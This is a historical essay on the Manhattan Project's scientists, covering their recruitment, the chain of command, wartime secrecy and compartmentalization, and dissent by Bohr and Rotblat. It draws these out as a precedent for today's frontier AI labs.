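# The Manhattan Project's scientists as a precedent for AI labs

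## How the physicists were gathered and who commanded them

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 and took its name from the Army office that managed it, the Manhattan Engineer District, first based in New York. The programme brought much of the Western world's talent in nuclear physics into a few secret laboratories, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some of the scientists tried to influence what the government did with the bomb, and later the law and the international body that would control atomic energy. Today a few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and commentators often compare their staff with the people who made the bomb. How much we can learn from the older case depends a good deal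 on who those scientists were and whom they answered to.

### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the split released, and Frisch named the process fission. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. Each fission also releases neutrons, usually two. If both split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step, a process called a chain reaction. Eighty doublings are enough to split about 10<sup>24</sup> nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Operators can hold a chain reaction steady to produce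 heat and power, but it causes an explosion if nothing checks it.

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. The Americans used two methods to get material for a bomb. One was to separate uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier. The other was to run a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium inside a reactor, which turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that also fissions and that chemists could extract.

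The discovery had come out of Nazi Germany, and several of the physicists quickest to see what it meant had fled Hitler's Europe. In August 1939 the Hungarian Leo Szilárd helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that the German government was probably supporting the research. According to the US Energy Department's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), Szilárd and his fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for warning Americans that German scientists might build a bomb first and that Hitler would be more than willing to use it. Roosevelt heard the letter's argument in October and set up a committee, which made its first outlay, $6,000, four months later. The British MAUD report of July 1941 finally moved Washington to act. It built on calculations by Frisch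 and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, and estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years.

The refugees had reason to worry. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April 1939, with a secret project in the war office immediately afterwards, and by 1941 the Americans knew that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had switched to uranium research. But according to a note in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a web edition of the official history, the United States had hardly any reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war. An American mission following the armies into Europe then learned that the German project had never left the laboratory stage and had foundered by mid-1942,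 about when the US Army took over the American programme. The fear that justified the bomb was therefore reasonable when the refugees first voiced it but out of date for most of the time they and their colleagues spent building the weapon, though nobody in the laboratories could have known this in 1942.

### Where they worked

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, usually called the Met Lab, developed reactors and the chemistry of plutonium. Its director, Arthur Compton, gathered the reactor research there early in 1942. On 2 December that year, the Italian émigré Enrico Fermi and his team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which gave half a watt, in a stack of graphite and uranium at the university's sports ground. Meanwhile, Glenn Seaborg's chemists worked out how to separate plutonium from the uranium around it.

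The Army's contractors separated uranium-235 in three plants at Oak Ridge, west of Knoxville, Tennessee, using magnets in one, porous barriers in another and heat in the third. By the end of the war, the site was using a seventh of the electricity generated in the country. Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium in three large reactors and in chemical plants 800 feet long that operators ran by remote control from behind concrete. The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford site. Some Chicago scientists had expected to keep control of the production reactors, and Gosling records their disappointment on learning that a private firm would have control instead.

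The uranium and plutonium went to Los Alamos, a former boys' school on a mesa in New Mexico. From the spring of 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory there that designed and built the bombs. He had asked for an isolated place where the scientists could talk freely to one another. Elsewhere in the project, workers generally learned only what their own tasks required. Other research stayed on university campuses, mainly under Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and Harold Urey at Columbia.

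### Few scientists, and cheap ones

Almost none of the Manhattan Project's workers were physicists. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the Army's personnel report to put peak employment, in mid-1944, at 125,310. Turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about half a million people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Most were building or running plants, and most didn't know what the plants were for.

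The figures for scientists are much less certain. Ord gives a range of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half at Los Alamos, but the project never took a careful census, and his range comes from a personal communication from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a history organization. His estimate for Los Alamos also doesn't quite fit Wellerstein's chart, which shows employment there never exceeding a couple of thousand. The chart counts contractors' employees at a given moment, so soldiers with technical training and people who stayed only a few months may account for some of the gap. Even at the top of Ord's range, scientists made up about two percent of everyone who worked on the bomb before the war ended.

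Scientific work also accounted for a small share of the cost. Ord puts all of it, theoretical and practical, at 8 percent, compared with 60 percent for Oak Ridge and 20 percent for Hanford. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending to the end of 1945. Los Alamos and general research and development together cost about $144 million, while the magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge alone cost $478 million.

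Yet money could not buy many more physicists. Training one takes years, and only six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. Radar and other war work competed for the same people. The United States had more physicists than its rivals because it had many well-funded universities and because Hitler had driven so many Jewish scientists abroad, but no government could do much to increase its supply once the war had started. Ord therefore treats scientists as a constraint separate from money and ordinary labour. He also thinks that without John von Neumann, Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky, the plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended. That judgement is hard to test, but the shortage of scientists is clear. In the autumn of 1944 James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the programme's senior administrators,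 was sending Los Alamos every scientist whom Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare.

Scarcity gave the physicists bargaining power on at least one occasion. The Army first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers. When Oppenheimer tried to recruit Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi from radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both objected that a military chain of command was unsuited to scientific work. Conant and General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, answered with a letter promising that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. Bacher came on the condition that he would resign the moment the Army militarized the laboratory, and Rabi agreed only to consult. The Army never did militarize it. The concession covered how the physicists would work but not what anyone would do with the bomb.

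Ordinary workers, by contrast, quit in large numbers without affecting policy. Wellerstein reports that a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford turned over every month, with three resignations for every dismissal. People cited illness, another job or the working conditions. They could hardly have objected to building an atomic bomb, since nobody had told them they were building one, and the Army could hire replacements. A physicist would have been far harder to replace, but a young one who resigned risked being drafted, since even at Los Alamos the younger men needed deferments to stay out of uniform.

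### The line of command

Until 1942 scientists more or less ran the American effort. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the government's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, reported directly to Roosevelt, and Compton, Lawrence and Urey each led part of the research under him. What Gosling calls the Top Policy Group set broad policy. Its five members, none of them a nuclear physicist, were Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall.

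The project needed the Army's engineers to build its factories, and Bush himself brought them in. In Gosling's account, research scientists had dominated the project until then, and afterwards they supported a construction programme. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command. His deputy described him as "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for" but said he would choose to work for him again. Groves wanted a bomb in time to use it in the war and judged every decision by that aim. A Military Policy Committee, with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, supervised him, and Bush hoped it would give scientists better access to decisions than they had had that summer.

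From late 1942, authority ran from the President through Stimson to Groves, and from Groves to the laboratory directors and industrial contractors. Physicists at Chicago answered to Compton, and those at Los Alamos to Oppenheimer. Secrecy kept this chain of command short and, as Gosling observes, let the project's managers make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. Funding continued as long as Groves had the White House's support.

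Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had not been briefed on the project as Vice President. Stimson gave him a full briefing on 25 April in a forty-five-minute meeting, part of which Groves attended. Germany surrendered on 7 May. Truman inherited a programme whose purpose, schedule and managers were already in place, and he had less than four months between the briefing and the bombing of Hiroshima.

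Stimson now added an advisory body beside the chain of command. The Interim Committee, which he appointed in May 1945, had the task of recommending how to use atomic weapons in the war and of working out an American position on atomic policy after it. Its members under Stimson included:

- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), all of them science administrators;
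- Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy;
- William Clayton, Assistant Secretary of State;
- James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State.

Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee as its Scientific Panel, which linked the laboratories to the people making policy. Three of the four ran laboratories under Groves, so a scientist who took his doubts about the bomb's use to Stimson through official channels had to go through much the same men who directed his work. As distinguished physicists, they could speak for the science, but no one had chosen them to represent their staffs, and in June they advised the committee on a question that divided those staffs.

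### The phrase "Manhattan Project" in AI policy

Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unlike the Manhattan Project, they have no general in command. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei personally make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people.

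American officials have compared AI development to the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk reported that the commission meant systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024) describes the proposal as a public-private partnership. The wartime laboratory, by contrast, was on an Army reservation in the desert. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department descends from the wartime project, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Scholars also use the comparison, and dispute it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons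 about AI.

The official calls invoke the urgency of a race. The scientists' side needs closer study, and we can compare its episodes by asking four questions about each. What did the scientists know at the time about the weapon, the enemy and the government's plans? Whom could they reach, and did they have to go through their own superiors? What could they refuse, given that they were hard to replace but the work was secret and the country was at war? What changed as a result in the use of the bomb, in law or policy, or in the standing of those who spoke up?

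## Secrecy inside the project, 1939–1945

Physicists began keeping fission secret before any government asked them to. Fermi later said that physicists, not generals or security officers, started the secrecy, and that Szilárd was the man most responsible (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Szilárd wanted laboratories to stop publishing their results but keep sending them to one another. The Army later built a different system, which kept the project's own staff from knowing what their colleagues were doing.

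### Szilárd's attempt to stop publication

Szilárd thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the proposal. They thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions Szilárd then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money because he took out patents.

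When news of fission reached Leo Szilárd in New York in January 1939, he went to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a chain reaction because it would probably never happen, while Szilárd wanted to assume that it would and take precautions. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that bombs might follow, and that he would cable if the New York physicists agreed to hold back their results. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, decided that Szilárd had probably dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

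The Columbia group had found the same thing and had sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Teller pressed Fermi to stop them. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said he would abide by the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist visiting the United States, went along with the plan, though he doubted anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution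 in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues could also hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. If someone else published first, the French team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than any weapon. The discovery also seemed to be public already, because an American news agency had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had made it first. Szilárd cabled that the Carnegie result concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure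 is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction.

The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The secret German meeting on fission took place a week after the paper appeared. Weart therefore calls the failure of Szilárd's plan disastrous. Yet even if the plan had succeeded, it might have gained only a short delay. Quist (2002) points out in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that groups in three countries, including the Soviet Union, measured the number of neutrons within weeks of one another.

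### The self-censorship of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilárd asked Lyman Briggs, who chaired Roosevelt's uranium committee, to do something about it. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, who still had reputations to build and would lose most by not publishing. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

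In February 1940 Szilárd sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite would work. When Szilárd asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request, and Fermi complied.

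In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into what we now call plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication.

In mid-June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on neptunium, the element that forms between uranium and plutonium on Turner's route. They had not seen how their work related to fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, was by then setting up a system to review such work before publication. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee read the papers by post, cleared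 the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit assured the authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date.

Within weeks Breit had all American fission research under control. Lawrence told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such plan. German troops were now pursuing the remains of the French army, which changed many minds, but Breit's scheme also answered two of the objections from Paris, because a physicist with a position in the National Academy of Sciences ran it and authors kept their claim to be first. When Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium the following winter, it sent two letters to the *Physical Review*. The details stayed out of print until after the war, according to an essay in the review journal *Inference* on Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

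### What Germany missed

The graphite figure is the secret most likely to have mattered. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist also believes that the German programme would have gone better with it.

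Both judgements assume that the Germans would have read the figure and trusted it over their own. The reception of other published work gives some reason to doubt this. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite is and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. None of the countries that could have used it seems to have noticed. The Soviets gained nothing from it either, because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which would need enriched uranium to work. Similarly, Soviet scientists found the neptunium letter useful only three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium. A paper by Fermi might have drawn more attention in Berlin than the Soviet one did.

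Turner's silence did much less to hold Germany back. Ord reports that German scientists worked out the plutonium route independently in July 1940, about two months after Turner, and had isolated neptunium by May 1941. They then looked for plutonium but failed to find it because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. But the Soviets did not think of plutonium until their spies supplied the idea in 1943, so the secrecy may have held back the Soviet Union, which had not been Szilárd's main worry.

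In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published Katja Grace's 72-page investigation of whether Szilárd's campaign had reduced the danger from nuclear weapons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Hatz summarizes her verdict as limited or ambiguous success: his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to. That fits the evidence on Germany, where graphite is the only strong case and even that depends on a German mistake.

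### Compartmentalization and the Los Alamos exception

Breit's committee kept papers from the public and from foreign laboratories, but its members still read them. The Army's need-to-know rule inside the project, called compartmentalization, was stricter. Richard Feynman, then a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know even that much. He adds that the Army meant to keep all the information from Los Alamos in one place, so even a scientist with a good reason to visit another plant had to argue for it.

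Groves also had rules about what could be published outside the project. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he says that nothing should appear in print if it disclosed vital information or drew attention to any part of the project. He particularly wanted to keep such information out of publications likely to be read by an enemy agent or by anyone who knew enough science to guess. He feared that foreign intelligence services would piece the project together from scraps of published information.

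At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer got the free discussion he had asked for, as an exception to compartmentalization. The problems in designing a bomb were hard to work on separately. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed depends on how neutrons behave in the metal, and the way to bring the pieces together depends on both, so a specialist who knew only his own part could easily solve the wrong problem. When Feynman arrived, a colleague stood at a blackboard on wheels and explained everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, would argue ideas through with him. Bohr, who had escaped to the West and visited under a false name, asked for Feynman because Feynman was the only one who would tell him when an idea was crazy.

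In return, the scientists accepted more isolation from everyone else. They lived inside fences and agreed to leave their letters unsealed for the censors, which the Army called voluntary because it had no right to censor mail within the United States. The freedom to talk did not extend to everyone at Los Alamos. The Army had picked bright high-school graduates with engineering ability, put them in barracks there and set them to punching cards for IBM calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain the work to them. The group began to work nights and invent better methods, and solved nine problems in three months.

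Feynman credits the explanation alone for making the young men about nine times as fast, but other things changed too. He had replaced a supervisor who was so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, and the group learned to run two or three problems at once. Still, the young men found some of the improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the numbers meant.

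### Danger at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge plants had to measure how much uranium-235 their product contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected, then gave way. There, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. When he asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, they said yes. He asked whether it might explode, and they told him they had never heard of that danger.

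The Army had thought about the danger but did not know enough physics to judge it. Officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms by Feynman's account, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons cause fission much more readily. In a solution, Feynman says, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium is enough to start a chain reaction. The reaction would release radiation that could kill people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb.

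Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place in the plant where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely accumulate in one place, one group for solutions and the other for dry powder. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge* puts the visit in 1944 and identifies the plant as Y-12, the electromagnetic separation plant. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass through the wall between them. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to keep the boxes farther apart.

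A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. He then said what Oppenheimer had told him to say in an emergency, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Afterwards the company set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants.

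Feynman told this story years later, for laughs and with himself as the hero. His claim that the plant would have blown up is too strong. Groves counted eight deaths in accidents during plant operations up to December 1946, according to a passage from his memoir in Isegoria's *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive*. Five workers were electrocuted, and the others died from gas, burns and a fall. None died in a chain reaction. The danger may have been smaller than Feynman thought, or the warning may have worked. Either way, people were designing a plant for enriched uranium without knowing that water made it more dangerous, and a scientist discovered the problem only because he had gone there about something else.

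### Who could discuss policy

In 1941 Roosevelt reserved policy on the bomb for the Top Policy Group, and Bush told the scientists to keep out of it. Secrecy made that easy to enforce. A physicist with doubts could not take them to a newspaper, a congressman, or even most of his colleagues at other sites without revealing something he had promised to protect. Staff at Los Alamos could write to their senators to complain about how the Army ran the place, and Feynman once used this freedom to describe a hole in the fence, but they could not tell a senator what the place was for. In June 1945 Chicago scientists set out an argument about the bomb's use in the Franck Report, and the Army censored it.

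Secrecy also helps officials deflect criticism. As Quist observes, an official can claim that anyone who knew what he knew would agree with him, and people without access to the information cannot check. In their 2021 study of early nuclear diplomacy, which Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within an organization and weaken the trust that cooperation depends on.

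Still, some physicists who knew much about the bomb showed little interest in what happened to it. Feynman says he did not worry about big decisions at Los Alamos. On their Sunday walks, the mathematician John von Neumann told him that he did not have to be responsible for the world he was in, and Feynman says this advice made him happy ever after. Compartmentalization cannot explain his attitude, since he worked where discussion was freest. The pace of the work and the habit of leaving policy to others must also have mattered.

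### Groves's defence and Szilárd's criticism

Groves acknowledged that his system could hinder scientists' work. In February 1946 he told a Senate committee that a scientist does better work the more he knows about his own field and related ones. But in atomic research, he said, military security "overrides that", even if it reduced a scientist's ability to do his best. In defense of the system, he could point to the two kinds of bomb the project had built in under three years. Openness also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned a great deal through the laboratory's open discussions and passed it to the Soviet Union.

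Szilárd, who had done the most to start the secrecy, came to oppose the Army's version of it. He complained that compartmentalization slowed the work by separating people who each held part of an answer, and Weart records that he later argued strongly for open publication. His opposition was only partly a reversal, because his 1939 plan would have kept results out of journals but sent them to every cooperating laboratory. Under compartmentalization, even a laboratory in the project might not receive them.

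Events before Groves arrived give his complaint some support. For two years the Americans considered only slow neutrons for a uranium bomb, though the heat of such a reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. The British had realised that fast neutrons would solve this problem and explained it in the MAUD report, but Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The scientists learned of it only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Ord blames a badly run committee, so secrecy may not deserve all the blame, but the report would have been much harder to lose if more people had read it. A 1946 review of American wartime science, which Quist quotes, supported Szilárd's general view, concluding that speed was the best security and that secrecy had merely slowed American production.

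The size of the delay caused by compartmentalization is unknown because there was no comparable project without it. The cases of the IBM group and the Oak Ridge plant suggest that Groves could have told many workers more at little risk. The IBM group needed to know what its numbers meant, and the Oak Ridge workers needed to know how neutrons behave in water. Neither piece of information would have revealed the design of a bomb to a foreign government.

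### How secrecy gave itself away

Hiding a large project changes things that outsiders can see. When Feynman's group left Princeton for New Mexico, security officers told everyone to buy train tickets somewhere else, because staff at such a small station would notice a rush of tickets to Albuquerque. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else did that, he could safely buy his in Princeton. The ticket clerk immediately connected him with the crates of equipment the group had been sending to Albuquerque for weeks.

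A bigger clue was the disappearance of prominent American physicists' and chemists' names from scientific journals. Soviet physicists noticed this and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940, which seems early, since Breit's committee began its work only that summer. He doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue. They might have kept publishing harmless papers under the same names, but that would have taken time the scientists needed for the project.

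Groves knew that secrecy would be harder to keep after the war, when the scientists would leave with what they knew. So he commissioned a public account from the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, and the government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. It left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. The report gave Groves a clear line to enforce, because scientists could talk about what was in it and the government could prosecute them for revealing the key secrets left out of it. A year later Congress wrote its own, much broader secrecy rules into law.

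Soviet spies had already supplied much of the information in the report, though the report helped the Soviets confirm it. But the first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Groves's side had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the second version. Within a few months Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line, and the missing sentence alerted them to a problem they would have to solve in their own reactors.

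## Los Alamos after the German threat faded, 1944–1945

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would build an atomic bomb first. The secrecy that hid the project from Germany also kept most of them from knowing much about the German program, and they learned only late in the war that Germany was not building a bomb. By then the American bomb was nearly ready, the United States was still fighting Japan, and almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working.

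### What the Allies learned about the German project

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. That June Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work and asked for some. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and had started earlier, an assumption that also strengthened his case for a bigger American programme. But according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed.

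The British were the first to conclude, by the end of 1943, that the German project was making no real progress. They had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, a chemist at the scientific publisher Springer. They could also easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, which suggested that he was not running a large secret effort. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Michael Perrin, who advised British intelligence on nuclear matters, privately told Groves in 1943 what the British had concluded. Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

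Groves explained his position in a January 1944 letter to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but reports kept coming in that the Germans had enough uranium, and their scientists had taken an early interest in fission. He wanted both facts explained away before he would disregard the danger. The British evidence is unlikely to have satisfied him, since it was mostly that spies had not found a bomb project, and they could have missed one. Stimson changed his mind sooner. In February 1944 he told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

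Positive evidence came in November 1944, when Alsos, the American mission that followed the armies into Europe, reached Strasbourg and examined the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Complete confirmation came in the spring, when the mission seized the remaining German scientists and materials.

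The news travelled slowly to Los Alamos. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes that the general tried to limit who heard of the Alsos finding so that the scientists would keep working, though Goudsmit probably told some people when he got back. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, the physicist Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, recalls understanding only at the end of the war that the Germans had made no real progress. But by the winter of 1944, anyone could see without a secret report that Germany was losing, and anyone at Los Alamos could compare the size of the American effort with what a country under heavy bombing could manage.

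### Niels Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr was already thinking about the world after the war when he reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943. According to FAS, he seems to have told Oppenheimer then that nuclear weapons would change warfare completely and make wars impossible to win. He also expected a nuclear arms race between East and West. Wilson later called him almost the conscience of the project.

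Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the war ended. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt, Churchill and the project's leaders to consider sharing the technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union was still an ally and nobody had yet built a bomb, so an offer to share the technology could hardly have looked like a threat.

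Bohr got his case to Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Roosevelt was sympathetic but wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr met him in London. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a memorandum turning the proposal down. They also agreed in it that the bomb, once available, "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". When Einstein heard of Bohr's failure, he suggested that the scientists themselves inform leading colleagues in the countries that mattered. Bohr refused because he thought they should follow wartime security rules.

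Frankfurter's help let Bohr put his case to Roosevelt without going through Groves. Roosevelt heard him out but did not change policy. The refusal kept less from the Soviet Union than intended, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since at least 1943. No one knows whether Stalin would have agreed to control in exchange for an early approach.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Bohr often came to Joseph Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC on Rotblat's radio, and sometimes he stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. That year Rotblat saw that a bomb might be possible, and for months he agonized over whether to work on it. Germany's conquest of Poland convinced him to do it. He reasoned that the Allies needed a bomb to deter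 Hitler from using one.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) publicly explained for the first time why he had left the project. The museum's extract from that article begins with a dinner at the Chadwicks' house at Los Alamos in March 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves, a frequent guest, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat saw the remark as a betrayal of an ally. He was also beginning to doubt that Germany could build a bomb, because he had seen how much labour and money the Americans were spending on theirs. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

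In October Chadwick, who by now headed the British mission in Washington, told Rotblat that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave a few days later. In a 1989 interview, published by the Nuclear Museum as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, the historian Martin Sherwin questioned the October date because Alsos had not yet made its discovery. Rotblat insisted on it, and he may well have been right, since the British had reached their conclusion about the Germans the year before and Chadwick was in a position to know.

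Rotblat's request to leave raised security concerns. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, showed Chadwick a thick file in which agents accused Rotblat of spying. They claimed that he planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a rule by visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, though he had Chadwick's permission and said he was only trying to help her. The agents had given dates for conversations that he could show never took place, and de Silva conceded that the file was worthless. He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

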